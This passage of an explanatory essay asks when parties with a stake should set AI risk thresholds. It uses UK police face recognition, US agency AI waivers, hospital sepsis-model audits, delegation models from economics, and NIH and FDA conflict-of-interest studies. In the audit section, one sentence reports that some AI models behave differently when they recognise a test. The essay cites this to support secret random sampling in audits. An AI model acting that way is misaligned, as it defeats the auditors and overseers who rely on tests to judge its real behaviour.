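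Meanwhile, police were still making arrests after false matches. In January 2026 officers handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton and held him for almost ten hours. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage, who was wanted for a burglary 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police later wrote to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, the force denied racial profiling because officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest. That check was meant to catch the software's mistake, but the officers made the same mistake.

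The Home Office had asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators hadn't known that a match was a lead, not evidence, and officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

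Forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. These figures come from the inspection, as reported in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. The inspectors may have counted differently from the NPCC, but 74 per cent is much closer to the earlier 56 per cent than to the 14 per cent under the higher threshold. CaraComp adds that police don't always record their searches. A force without records may not know that it made a wrongful arrest, so it is less reassuring that, according to the NPCC's documents, no force had reported one from the system by November 2025.

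Police forces sometimes choose the stricter option. Essex Police paused its live face recognition, which scans people as they walk past a camera, after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias and before the regulator audited the force, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The regulator's audits of five forces found better compliance in live scanning than in searches of old images, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*.

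The government now wants to take some of these decisions away from the police. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes a law to create an independent body with powers to monitor forces and enforce standards. This body could ask for the threshold and the evidence behind it, neither of which the public has now.

### US departments and their own waivers

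American federal agencies work under written rules for their own AI, but they also decide when some of those rules apply. The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum requires extra care with "high-impact" AI, which ML Strategies (2025) describes as AI whose output is the basis for decisions on matters such as civil rights, housing, credit or health. An agency must test such a system and assess its effects before using it. The agency must also give affected people a remedy or an appeal, and stop or pause any use that doesn't comply, according to the National Law Review.

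The memorandum lists purposes presumed to be high-impact, but the agency can decide that a particular system doesn't qualify. Suppose a benefits office uses software to score claims for signs of fraud. The minimum practices apply if officials regard the score as the main reason for stopping a payment, but officials who regard it as one hint among many may conclude that the practices don't apply. The British police similarly describe face matches as leads that are never the sole basis for a decision, yet officers arrested Choudhury after a match.

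An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a minimum practice for a particular use. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The first ground makes sense when, for example, a long assessment would delay a flood warning. The second could reward agencies for depending on a system, because an agency that has built its work around one can more easily argue that losing it would be unacceptable.

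The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates" and makes them responsible for both promoting AI across their agencies and reducing the risks of its high-impact uses. The same officers could already grant waivers under the Biden administration's earlier memorandum. But an officer whose success depends on how quickly the agency adopts AI has a stronger reason to grant one.

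Agencies must leave more of a public record than the British police did. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires a yearly inventory of AI uses, with information on waivers, and agencies must publish a justification for each waiver. An outsider can therefore find out that an agency skipped a test, though the agency writes the justification itself. The rules don't cover national security systems, according to Mondaq's *OMB directs agencies to accelerate AI adoption and devise governance strategy*, so they exclude much of the NSA's work.

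The Department of Homeland Security's inventory for 2025 lists Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets immigration officers identify people by scanning their faces. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of the department's agencies, classed the app as high-impact and already in use, while its impact assessment was still in progress. Officers had been using the app since the spring of 2025, so they were scanning people's faces before the assessment meant to protect those people was finished. This didn't necessarily break the rules, because the memorandum gave agencies a year to put the minimum practices in place.

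### Hospitals that test what they buy

Hospitals have used their own records to catch a developer's mistakes. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic patient records, sells a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when researchers at the University of Michigan checked it at their own hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the threshold the researchers studied, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, about two-thirds. It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, only about one in eight of which involved sepsis.

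The Michigan researchers also measured the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022 the company released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

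A later Michigan study found a problem that only someone with detailed records of the patients' care could have noticed. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, retested Epic's model using predictions from different stages of patients' care. It scored 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, it scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. The model seems to have done well partly by picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so a hospital that looked only at the first score could have bought an alarm that added little to what its doctors knew.

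Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* that 65 per cent of hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to have done local tests if they had high profit margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models.

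*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from the US health department's office for health technology, reported higher figures for 2024, when 82 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI checked it for accuracy and 74 per cent checked it for bias. The two analyses may not count the same kinds of test, so the rise in testing may be smaller than it appears. Both rely on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital can answer yes after a brief check or a thorough study. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI, and those that do buy a model are the least able to find out whether the developer's figures hold for their patients.

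### Who bore the errors and who could see them

| User | Who bears the errors | Who could see the results |
|---|---|---|
| UK police | People who resemble a suspect, and victims of crime when a search misses the culprit | The Home Office from March 2024, police chiefs from September 2024, the regulator from late November 2025 and the public from December 2025 |
| US departments | People whose payments, freedom or rights depend on the decision | The public, for inventories and waivers outside national security |
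| US hospitals | Patients whose illness the model misses, and staff who answer false alarms | The hospital, and others if it publishes |

The hospital's interests were closest to those of the people at risk. Its nurses and doctors had to answer thousands of false alarms, so the hospital had its own reason to find out whether the model worked. Michigan's researchers could also publish a result that embarrassed the supplier without giving up anything the hospital needed. By contrast, the police gained leads when they lowered their threshold, and most of the extra risk fell on people outside the force.

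NPL was independent and found the bias, but it had no say over the threshold, and nobody published its findings for about 20 months after the Home Office first saw them. The people harmed knew even less. Choudhury didn't learn that software had picked him out until he complained to the police. A patient whose sepsis was missed by hospital software would probably never find out, because nobody on the ward would know that an alarm should have sounded.

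## When should an expert with a stake be allowed to decide?

The British police chiefs who lowered the face-recognition threshold knew more about detective work than anyone who might have overruled them, but their forces also benefited from the extra leads this produced. Economists have studied this kind of conflict since the 1970s, often using the example of a head office that depends on a better-informed manager. They weigh the expert's stake against the outsider's ignorance in their models, which give a fairly clear answer about when the expert should decide.

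### How a stake moves the threshold

Suppose one use of an AI system brings 1 unit of benefit but does 20 units of harm if it goes wrong. If the chance of harm is 5 per cent, the expected harm is 0.05 × 20 = 1, equal to the benefit. The use is therefore worth allowing up to a 5 per cent risk.

Now suppose the user gets the whole benefit but bears only a quarter of the harm, while third parties bear the rest. The user stands to lose 5 instead of 20, so it breaks even at a risk of 20 per cent. Any use with a risk between 5 and 20 per cent looks worthwhile to the user but does more harm than good overall. At 12 per cent, for example, the user expects to gain 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, while the user and third parties together expect to lose 2.4 − 1 = 1.4.

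A stake can also make a user too strict. A user that bears all the harm but gets only a quarter of the benefit breaks even at a risk of 0.25 ÷ 20, or 1.25 per cent. It therefore rejects uses with a risk between 1.25 and 5 per cent, even though they would do some good on balance. A hospital might be in this position if it had to pay for all of a system's mistakes while most of the benefit went to patients.

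The bias depends on the ratio between the user's share of the benefit and its share of the harm. A user that gets half the benefit and bears half the harm breaks even at 5 per cent, as society does, even though third parties suffer the other half of the harm. In principle, a user that kept the whole benefit would also break even at 5 per cent if the law made it compensate everyone it harmed. But it is hard to put a price on ten hours in a police cell, and people who never learn that software played a part are unlikely to claim compensation.

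### What happens when only the user knows the right level

An outsider could set the limit at 5 per cent if everyone knew the benefit and the harm, but the user often knows much more about both. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of a well-informed expert whose interests differ from those of the person they advise. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) examines when that person should let the expert decide instead of taking advice.

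Suppose the permitted risk is measured on a scale from 0, the strictest level anyone would consider, to 1, the loosest. The right level is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, and only the user knows where. The user always wants a level higher than the right one by a fixed amount, b. If the right level is 0.5 and b is 0.2, the user wants 0.7. The loss is the square of the error, so an error of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04, and doubling the error quadruples the loss. The fixed gap is a simplification, since the user in the harm example always wants four times the right level of risk.

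If the user decides, the standard is always too high by b, so the loss is b². The loss is 0.040 when b is 0.2 and 0.090 when b is 0.3.

An outsider with no information does best to choose 0.5, the middle of the scale. That choice may be wrong by anything from 0 to 0.5, and its squared error averages 1/12, or about 0.083. The outsider therefore does worse than the user when b is 0.2 but slightly better when b is 0.3. The two do equally well when b is about 0.29.

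An outsider could decide after asking the user for advice, but the user has a reason to exaggerate. If the outsider took the user's number at face value, the user would add 0.2 to the true value. An outsider who expected this would subtract 0.2, and the user would then add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the expert, here the user, reports only which of several ranges the true value lies in.

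When b is 0.2, the user can credibly report only whether the right level is below or above 0.1. The outsider responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.05 or 0.55. If the right level is exactly 0.1, the user wants 0.3, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no preference between them. It prefers 0.05 when the right level is lower and 0.55 when it is higher, so it reports the correct range. The squared error within a range of length L averages L²/12, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1²/12 + 0.9 × 0.9²/12, or about 0.061.

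The dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b, so it moves down as the stake, b, grows and reaches the bottom of the scale when b is 0.25. Above that, the user would report the high range whatever the truth, and the outsider learns nothing. With b at 0.3, the loss after hearing the user is 0.083, the same as with no information.

With two ranges, the loss is b² + 1/48, compared with b² if the user decides. More ranges are possible when b is small, but the loss is still smaller if the user decides. So in this model, an outsider who can learn anything useful by asking the user does better by letting the user decide. Dessein similarly found, under broader assumptions, that delegating is better than asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the outsider's uncertainty.

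This result counts against the common arrangement in which users advise and a regulator decides, but it holds only for claims the regulator can't check. If a hospital hands over its patient records, for example, the regulator can check whether it is exaggerating.

### Letting the user decide under a cap

The outsider can do better by setting an upper limit in advance and letting the user choose freely below it. The economist Bengt Holmström developed the theory of such limits in the 1970s. Melumad and Shibano studied the related problem of getting information from an affected party without paying for it in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (1991), and gave regulation as one example.

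The best cap in this model is 1 − b, where b is how much more than the right level the user wants. If b is 0.2, the cap is 0.8, and the user reaches it whenever the right level is 0.6 or higher. In those cases the right level averages 0.8, which is what the outsider would choose if it knew only that the user had reached the cap. A higher or lower cap would not equal the average right level in the cases where the user reached it.

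In the 60 per cent of cases where the right level is below 0.6, the user overshoots by b = 0.2 and the loss is 0.2², or 0.04. In the other 40 per cent, the cap holds the level at 0.8, the error ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, and its square averages 0.4²/12, or about 0.013. The average loss across all cases is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.013, or about 0.029. With b at 0.3 and a cap of 0.7, the same calculation gives 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.054. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the general formula, b² − (4/3)b³, for any b up to 0.5.

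| Who sets the level | Loss if b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| The outsider, after hearing the user | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The outsider, with no information | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The user, under the best cap | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.083 |

The cap hardly matters when the stake is small, because the user seldom reaches it and does little damage below it. It helps most when the stake is moderate. When the stake b is 0.5, the best cap is 0.5 and the user always chooses it, so the result is the same as if the outsider set the level itself.

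A neutral go-between could also help by hearing the user in private and passing on only a recommendation. The best possible go-between cuts the loss to 0.053 when b is 0.2 and to 0.070 when b is 0.3, according to a formula that Jain and Roy take from earlier work. This is better than direct advice but no better than the cap.

The cap works only if the outsider lets the user's choice stand. If b is 0.2 and the user picks 0.6, the outsider can work out that the right level is 0.4 and will be tempted to impose it. A user who expected this would pick a higher number, and its choices would soon reveal as little as its advice. For similar reasons, Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the outsider worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. The user knows the cap before it chooses, but under a veto it has to guess what the outsider will reject, so it proposes what it expects the outsider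 to accept.

Users might well agree to a cap if the alternative were an outsider who always chose 0.5. When b is 0.3, the cap reduces the user's loss, measured against what the user wants, from 0.173 to 0.072. But Melumad and Shibano showed that when the two sides disagree enough, an arrangement that draws out the informed party's knowledge can benefit the decision maker at that party's expense. Some users will therefore resist a cap that would serve the public.

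### What if the outsider can run its own tests?

An outsider can usually find out something about an AI system for itself, contrary to the assumption so far. For example, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) measured the police software's errors without relying on the police to describe them.

If the outsider tests the system and acts on an estimate of the right level that is correct on average, its expected loss is the estimate's variance, or average squared error. The outsider does better than an uncapped user when this variance is below b². If b is 0.2, the variance must be below 0.04, which means a typical error of less than 0.2. To do better than a user under the best cap, the outsider needs a variance below 0.029, which means a typical error of less than about 0.17.

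The outsider can reduce the variance by running more tests. If a single test has an error variance of 0.16, the average of five independent tests has a variance of 0.032, which is enough to beat the uncapped user. Six tests bring it down to 0.027, which beats the capped user too. If b is only 0.1, the outsider needs 17 tests to beat even the uncapped user. An outside laboratory is therefore most valuable when the user has a large stake, and may not be worth its cost when the stake is small.

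However, averaging removes only random errors. If every test uses sharper photographs than the police get from street cameras, all the tests will share the same error, no matter how many are run. An outsider whose tests all err by 0.2 in the same direction does no better than a user whose b is 0.2.

The user can even cause such a shared mistake. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) models an audit in which the organisation using an AI system declares how often it meets each kind of case, and the auditor draws tests in those proportions. Suppose a system fails in 1 per cent of easy cases and 10 per cent of hard ones, and half of its real cases are hard, so it fails 5.5 per cent of the time overall. If the user declares that only a tenth of the cases are hard, the audit will find a failure rate of about 1.9 per cent, even though nobody has tampered with the tests.

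deVadoss proposes charging the user a penalty that grows with the gap between the declared cases and the real ones. No finite penalty makes perfect honesty the user's best choice, but a larger one limits how many failures the user can hide. deVadoss also proposes that the auditor pick a random sample of real cases in advance and keep the selection secret until the system has dealt with them, because some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Someone independent must then decide which outcomes count as failures, because a user that made those judgements could corrupt the results of even a perfectly random sample. deVadoss tested these ideas only in simulations, so their cost in a working hospital or police force is unknown.

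Testing can also make the user less forthcoming. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) gave the decision maker in Crawford and Sobel's model some imperfect information of its own, and found that the expert may then reveal less. A regulator that can run only a few rough tests has to take this drawback into account.

The British police therefore had a weaker claim to decide than the simple model suggests. They knew more than NPL about the value of a lead, but the published figures count leads without showing how many were correct. The University of Michigan's hospital had a stronger claim, because its interests were closer to its patients' and an outsider would have needed its records to learn much.

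### What if nobody knows how large the stake is?

To set the best cap, the outsider has to know b. A small mistake adds little to the loss. If the outsider sets a cap of 0.8 for a user whose b is really 0.3, the loss is 0.057, compared with 0.054 with the best cap. But if b is really 0.4, the loss rises to 0.088, and the outsider would have done better to ignore the user and choose 0.5.

The outsider may also not know the direction of the user's stake. The National Security Agency, for example, has reasons to label too many AI models as dangerous hackers and reasons to label too few. A cap on permitted risk doesn't restrain a user that wants the level too low, but the outsider can also set a floor. If the user has to choose between 0.2 and 0.8, the expected loss is 0.029 whether the user wants 0.2 too much or 0.2 too little, because only one of the two limits affects its choice. The floor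 does no harm if the user turns out to be lenient. The agency's benchmark is secret, though, so only an outsider with a security clearance could set sensible limits for it.

An expert's stake can also change with public news. In Jain and Roy's main example, a regional manager wants more factory capacity than head office does, and the gap widens when a public forecast predicts strong demand. The manager's reports about local conditions then become less believable, even though the manager knows as much as before. A police force might want a looser threshold during a run of burglaries, when the public has the most reason to ask for its expertise. Jain and Roy conclude that when the decision maker can set a cap, the most valuable news is that the conflict is large, because it shows when to take discretion away.

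A cap is not always the best kind of limit. It works well here because the right level is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the right level is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9, and the user, who is better informed than the outsider, wants 0.1 more than the right level. If the outsider permits only 0.4 and 0.9, the user always picks the right one because it is closer to what the user wants. The best cap, 0.9, lets the user choose 0.5 when it should choose 0.4, for an average loss of 0.005. A short list of approved settings can therefore work better than a cap, provided the outsider knows roughly which settings are likely to be right.

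### What if the standard is more than one number?

A real safety standard can't be reduced to a single level of risk. For example, a 3 per cent cap on the overall rate of false matches would have let the police use a threshold of 0.80, even though the rate for Black women was much higher in NPL's test. An outsider could set a separate cap for each group, but would need far more evidence. deVadoss calculates that if a group makes up 1 per cent of real cases and the auditor samples those cases at random, the audit must be a hundred times as large as one for that group alone.

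An outsider with several decisions to make also has more ways to share them. A hospital may have no reason to mislead anyone about which patients a test should include, but have a large stake in how many missed cases count as a failure. Its b would be close to zero for the first decision, so it could make that one and leave the second to someone else.

Decisions can affect each other, however. In *Strategic control and strategic communication*, Alonso (2009) finds that when there are two activities, giving the expert control of one can make the expert more candid about the other. This can be worth the loss of control when the activities are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful, as with face searches and trained operators to check the matches. When the activities are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse and is never worthwhile. A regulator that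 split a standard between itself and a user would have to work out whether the decisions were complements or substitutes.

### Grant reviewers who judge their own field

Grant reviews at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offer a rare chance to measure expertise and bias separately. Committees of working scientists score applications for research money, and the NIH funds them almost entirely in order of score. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), Danielle Li examined 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005, about a quarter of them funded, to see whether reviewers judged work close to their own more accurately, more generously or both.

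Li counted an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so simply comparing close applicants with the rest would not have separated the effect of closeness from that of quality. Each committee had permanent members, who served for four years, and temporary members, who came in when needed. The two groups had similar scientific records, but permanent members gave the first assessment of far more applications and had more influence. Li therefore compared applicants in the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

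To measure an application's quality, Li searched for articles that the applicant had published on the same topic within a year of the review, and counted the citations those articles eventually received. The method works even for rejected applications, because applicants for these large grants usually present research that is almost finished. The articles also appeared too soon for the grant to have paid for them. Among applications with the same score, the funded ones didn't have systematically more citations than the unfunded ones.

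Each additional permanent reviewer who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4 per cent. Li attributed about 0.5 points of this to bias, roughly the effect of raising an application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But the same closeness made funding decisions over 50 per cent more responsive to quality, so weak applicants could lose by having a reviewer who knew their field well.

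Li then estimated which applications would have been funded if the committees had treated close applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced two to three per cent fewer articles and citations. The benefit of expertise was slightly greater than the harm from bias. In the published version of the study, Li (2017) wrote that the benefits "weakly dominate" the harm.

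Citations can't measure every effect of bias, because the data leave out people who were discouraged from applying. Li told the American Economic Association in *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that a field that looks like a closed club may put off students from minorities or rural institutions before they apply.

Other studies of reviewers have found bias in both directions. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals, forming 2,130 pairs, and found that evaluators gave lower scores to work close to their own expertise. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, found favouritism in the reviews of 7,981 manuscripts, where each step closer in the co-author network went with a score about 0.11 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Experts may judge work in their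 own area harshly but still favour people they know well. An outsider who assumed that every expert was too lenient about their own field would sometimes correct in the wrong direction.

The NIH reviewers also had much smaller stakes than most AI users. A reviewer gained no money when a related project won, and shared the decision with about 30 colleagues. NIH rules barred the applicants' co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing the application or voting on it, so Li measured only the milder bias that remained. In Li's model, which builds on Crawford and Sobel's, a committee stops listening to a reviewer whose bias grows too large. The results are therefore a good argument for keeping people with a mild stake on a panel, but a police force that sets its own threshold has a larger stake and no outside colleagues to outvote it.

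## What do votes on drug advisory committees show?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks advisory committees of outside experts whether drugs are safe and effective enough to approve. Unlike the NIH's reviewers, who earned nothing when a project they favoured won a grant, some committee members have money at stake because they own shares in drug companies or work for them as consultants. Meeting transcripts record how members voted and which financial ties they disclosed, so researchers can check whether members with ties vote differently.

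### Who votes and who decides

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees on subjects from cancer drugs to vaccines. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how they work. Most members serve for up to four years, and the FDA appoints temporary members when a meeting needs special knowledge. The two committees that review opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers. These committees may also include someone from the drug industry, who has no vote and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules. Most drug committee meetings also have a patient representative.

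At a meeting on a new drug, the company seeking approval (the sponsor) presents its evidence, and members of the public get time to speak. The committee discusses questions that the FDA has written and usually votes on them. The FDA then makes its own decision.

From 2010 to 2021 the FDA's decision matched the advisory committee's vote in 262 of 298 cases, or 88 per cent, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023). The members may have persuaded the FDA, or they may have predicted what it would have done anyway. Daval and colleagues also raise the possibility that the agency organises meetings to get the answer it wants. When the two disagreed about a new drug, the FDA was usually more lenient. It approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that committees had voted against, often years after the vote,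 when new evidence may have appeared.

The FDA also chooses when to ask for advice, and even a committee with no ties to industry can't object to a decision it isn't asked about. The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Across all its committees, it held 38 meetings in 2024 and 11 between January and 6 November 2025, according to *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen.

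### Recusals and waivers

Before each meeting, members report any interests that they, their spouses or their dependent children have in companies the discussion could affect, such as shares, consulting work and grants. If FDA staff find a conflict, they either exclude the member from the meeting or seek a waiver. The law allows a waiver if the interest is too small to affect the member's work, or if the committee's need for the member outweighs the conflict. The FDA must publish the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, along with the reasons for it and the type and size of the interest.

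In January 2025, for example, a waiver allowed a committee member to join a meeting on an injection for leg pain. The member owned shares in two competing firms, worth between $25,000 and $50,000. The FDA considered the member's expertise necessary and noted that the shares made up less than 5 per cent of the member's investments outside property.

Some members have no financial conflict but have what the FDA calls an "appearance issue", such as a close relationship with someone involved in the meeting. The FDA can authorise them to take part. It doesn't publish these authorisations, and officials told GAO that government ethics rules generally forbid publishing them.

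GAO examined the 17 meetings that the opioid committees held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent members 496 invitations, which led to 15 recusals, one waiver and seven authorisations for appearance issues. It gave members of the cancer drugs committee 24 waivers between June 2018 and the end of the 2024 fiscal year.

Outsiders can read a conflict-of-interest waiver but can't easily tell whether the FDA applies its rules consistently. The agency withdrew its guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and hadn't replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after a law required new guidance. GAO told the FDA to set a date for issuing the new guidance and to publish its current methods in the meantime. The health department, which includes the FDA, agreed.

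### Do members vote for the companies that pay them?

A 2005 meeting on the risks of three painkillers suggested that money could change a committee's decision. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, while members without ties cast 56 per cent. If the FDA had excluded the members with ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. But newspapers picked out this meeting because it looked bad, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

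Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, looked at all 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting member disclosed a financial tie at 73 per cent of the meetings, but members rarely recused themselves. Only 76 meetings had a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug that the researchers could analyse, and they used one vote from each.

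They first tested whether committees with a larger share of members with ties voted differently on the drug, and found no relationship. They then recounted without the votes of members with ties. This made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but never changed the result. The 31 meetings are weaker evidence than they seem, because removing votes can shrink the margin even when members with ties vote like everyone else. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three of its members have ties, the recount gives 9 to 0.

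The FDA then paid a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to extend the study. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added meetings up to March 2008, including some on vaccines and medical devices, for a total of 172. Among votes that were not unanimous, removing only the members with ties to the sponsor made the margin less favourable to the product at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

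Both teams also compared members with and without ties at the same meeting. The table gives the chance that a member with a tie voted for the product, divided by the chance that a member without one did. A figure of 1.20 means that if half of the members without ties voted yes, 60 per cent of those with ties did. The 95 per cent confidence interval is in brackets. If it includes 1, chance could easily explain the difference.

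| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues | Ackerley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

If anything, members with ties to the sponsor were less likely to vote for its product. Members with ties to a competitor were more likely to vote for it, even though approval could bring a rival into that competitor's market. Each team also ran a simulation that gave members with ties the same chance of voting yes as their colleagues at the same meeting. In the larger set of meetings, members with ties to competitors cast 95 votes for the products under review, compared with about 82 in the simulation, a difference that chance would not easily explain.

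The FDA took the earlier results as evidence that members tend to vote against their financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggested other explanations. They could compare members with sponsor ties at only 11 meetings, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The FDA may also have screened out the people with the most worrying ties to sponsors. Or any tie, even to a competitor, may be a sign that a member generally thinks well of the industry.

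Ackerley and colleagues looked at more meetings and found that excluding members with ties would have changed 7 of 139 outcomes. Six of these changes would have created or broken an even split. The seventh would have reversed a 9–6 vote in 2007 that the benefits of FluMist, a flu vaccine, outweighed its risks for children aged one to four with no history of wheezing.

Both studies could have missed a bias because they counted people who consulted for both the sponsor and its competitor in both groups, although it isn't clear which company those people had more reason to favor. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) separated these people from members with ties only to the sponsor. It also used much more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions from 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

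The odds of voting for the sponsor are the chance of a vote for it divided by the chance of a vote against it. Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of members with no ties. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds.

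Drug advisory committee members in general had a 52 per cent chance of voting for the sponsor, according to The Incidental Economist's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014). The chance was 63 per cent for members with ties only to the sponsor and 84 per cent for those who sat only on the sponsor's advisory boards. Members who owned shares only in the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, also voted for it more often, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016).

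These figures are imprecise. The p-value for the odds ratio of 4.97 implies a plausible range of about 1.6 to 15. The gap between 1.49 and 1.16 is small compared with the uncertainty in each, so it is unclear whether ties to several companies cancel out. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, object that some meetings had as many as 17 votes and so counted far more than meetings with one.

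The votes of advisory board members also have more than one possible explanation. Their fees may have influenced them, but companies choose their own advisers and may prefer doctors who already believe in the product. A doctor who has spent years helping to plan a drug's trials may also want it to succeed for reasons other than money. A ban would remove all of these members from the vote, but if most of them already believed in the drug, stopping the fees would change few votes.

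### Do the best experts have the most ties?

The FDA's main argument for waivers is that companies and regulators want the same people. An earlier report for the agency, *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), tested this on 124 standing members at 16 meetings. Its index of expertise combined years of experience, number of publications and H-index. A scientist has an H-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have each been cited at least 20 times.

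Members with waivers averaged 0.40 on the index, and members without them averaged 0.31. The median financial interest was worth $14,500, and the size of the interest had almost no relation to expertise, so the FDA could have set a lower cap on interests without disproportionately losing its most accomplished members.

Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta then looked for people who could replace 17 of the members with waivers. They found 70 candidates whose index was at least as high as the average for members with waivers, but many of the 70 had also disclosed company ties in their published papers. They didn't contact any of them, so they couldn't tell how many would have agreed to serve. They called the prospect of panels without any conflicts "speculative" and warned that the search could delay decisions.

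The index measures a career more than knowledge of a particular drug. Publication rates differ between fields, and a doctor who treats a rare disease every day may publish little. Kyle, who studied the committees using members' degrees, publications and grants, also found that members with industry ties published more and won more NIH grants. The two groups therefore probably differ in academic standing, but it is less certain that committees would judge drugs worse without the members who have ties.

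Some committees managed with few conflicts even before the rules became stricter. Lurie and colleagues found that in 7 of the 16 committees they studied, no more than 20 per cent of members' appearances involved ties, and they argued that the other committees could do the same with more effort. GAO's auditors had similarly said in 2008 that better recruitment could bring in qualified people without conflicts. But if most specialists in a disease work on company trials, a committee on that disease will find it harder to do without them.

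### What happened after the FDA excluded members with ties?

In 2007 Congress limited the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant, which made it possible to compare committees before and after the change. Until then, between 70 and 90 per cent of meetings on particular drugs had at least one member with a conflict, according to Golec and Cooper. The share fell to 29 per cent in 2008 and 3 per cent in 2010.

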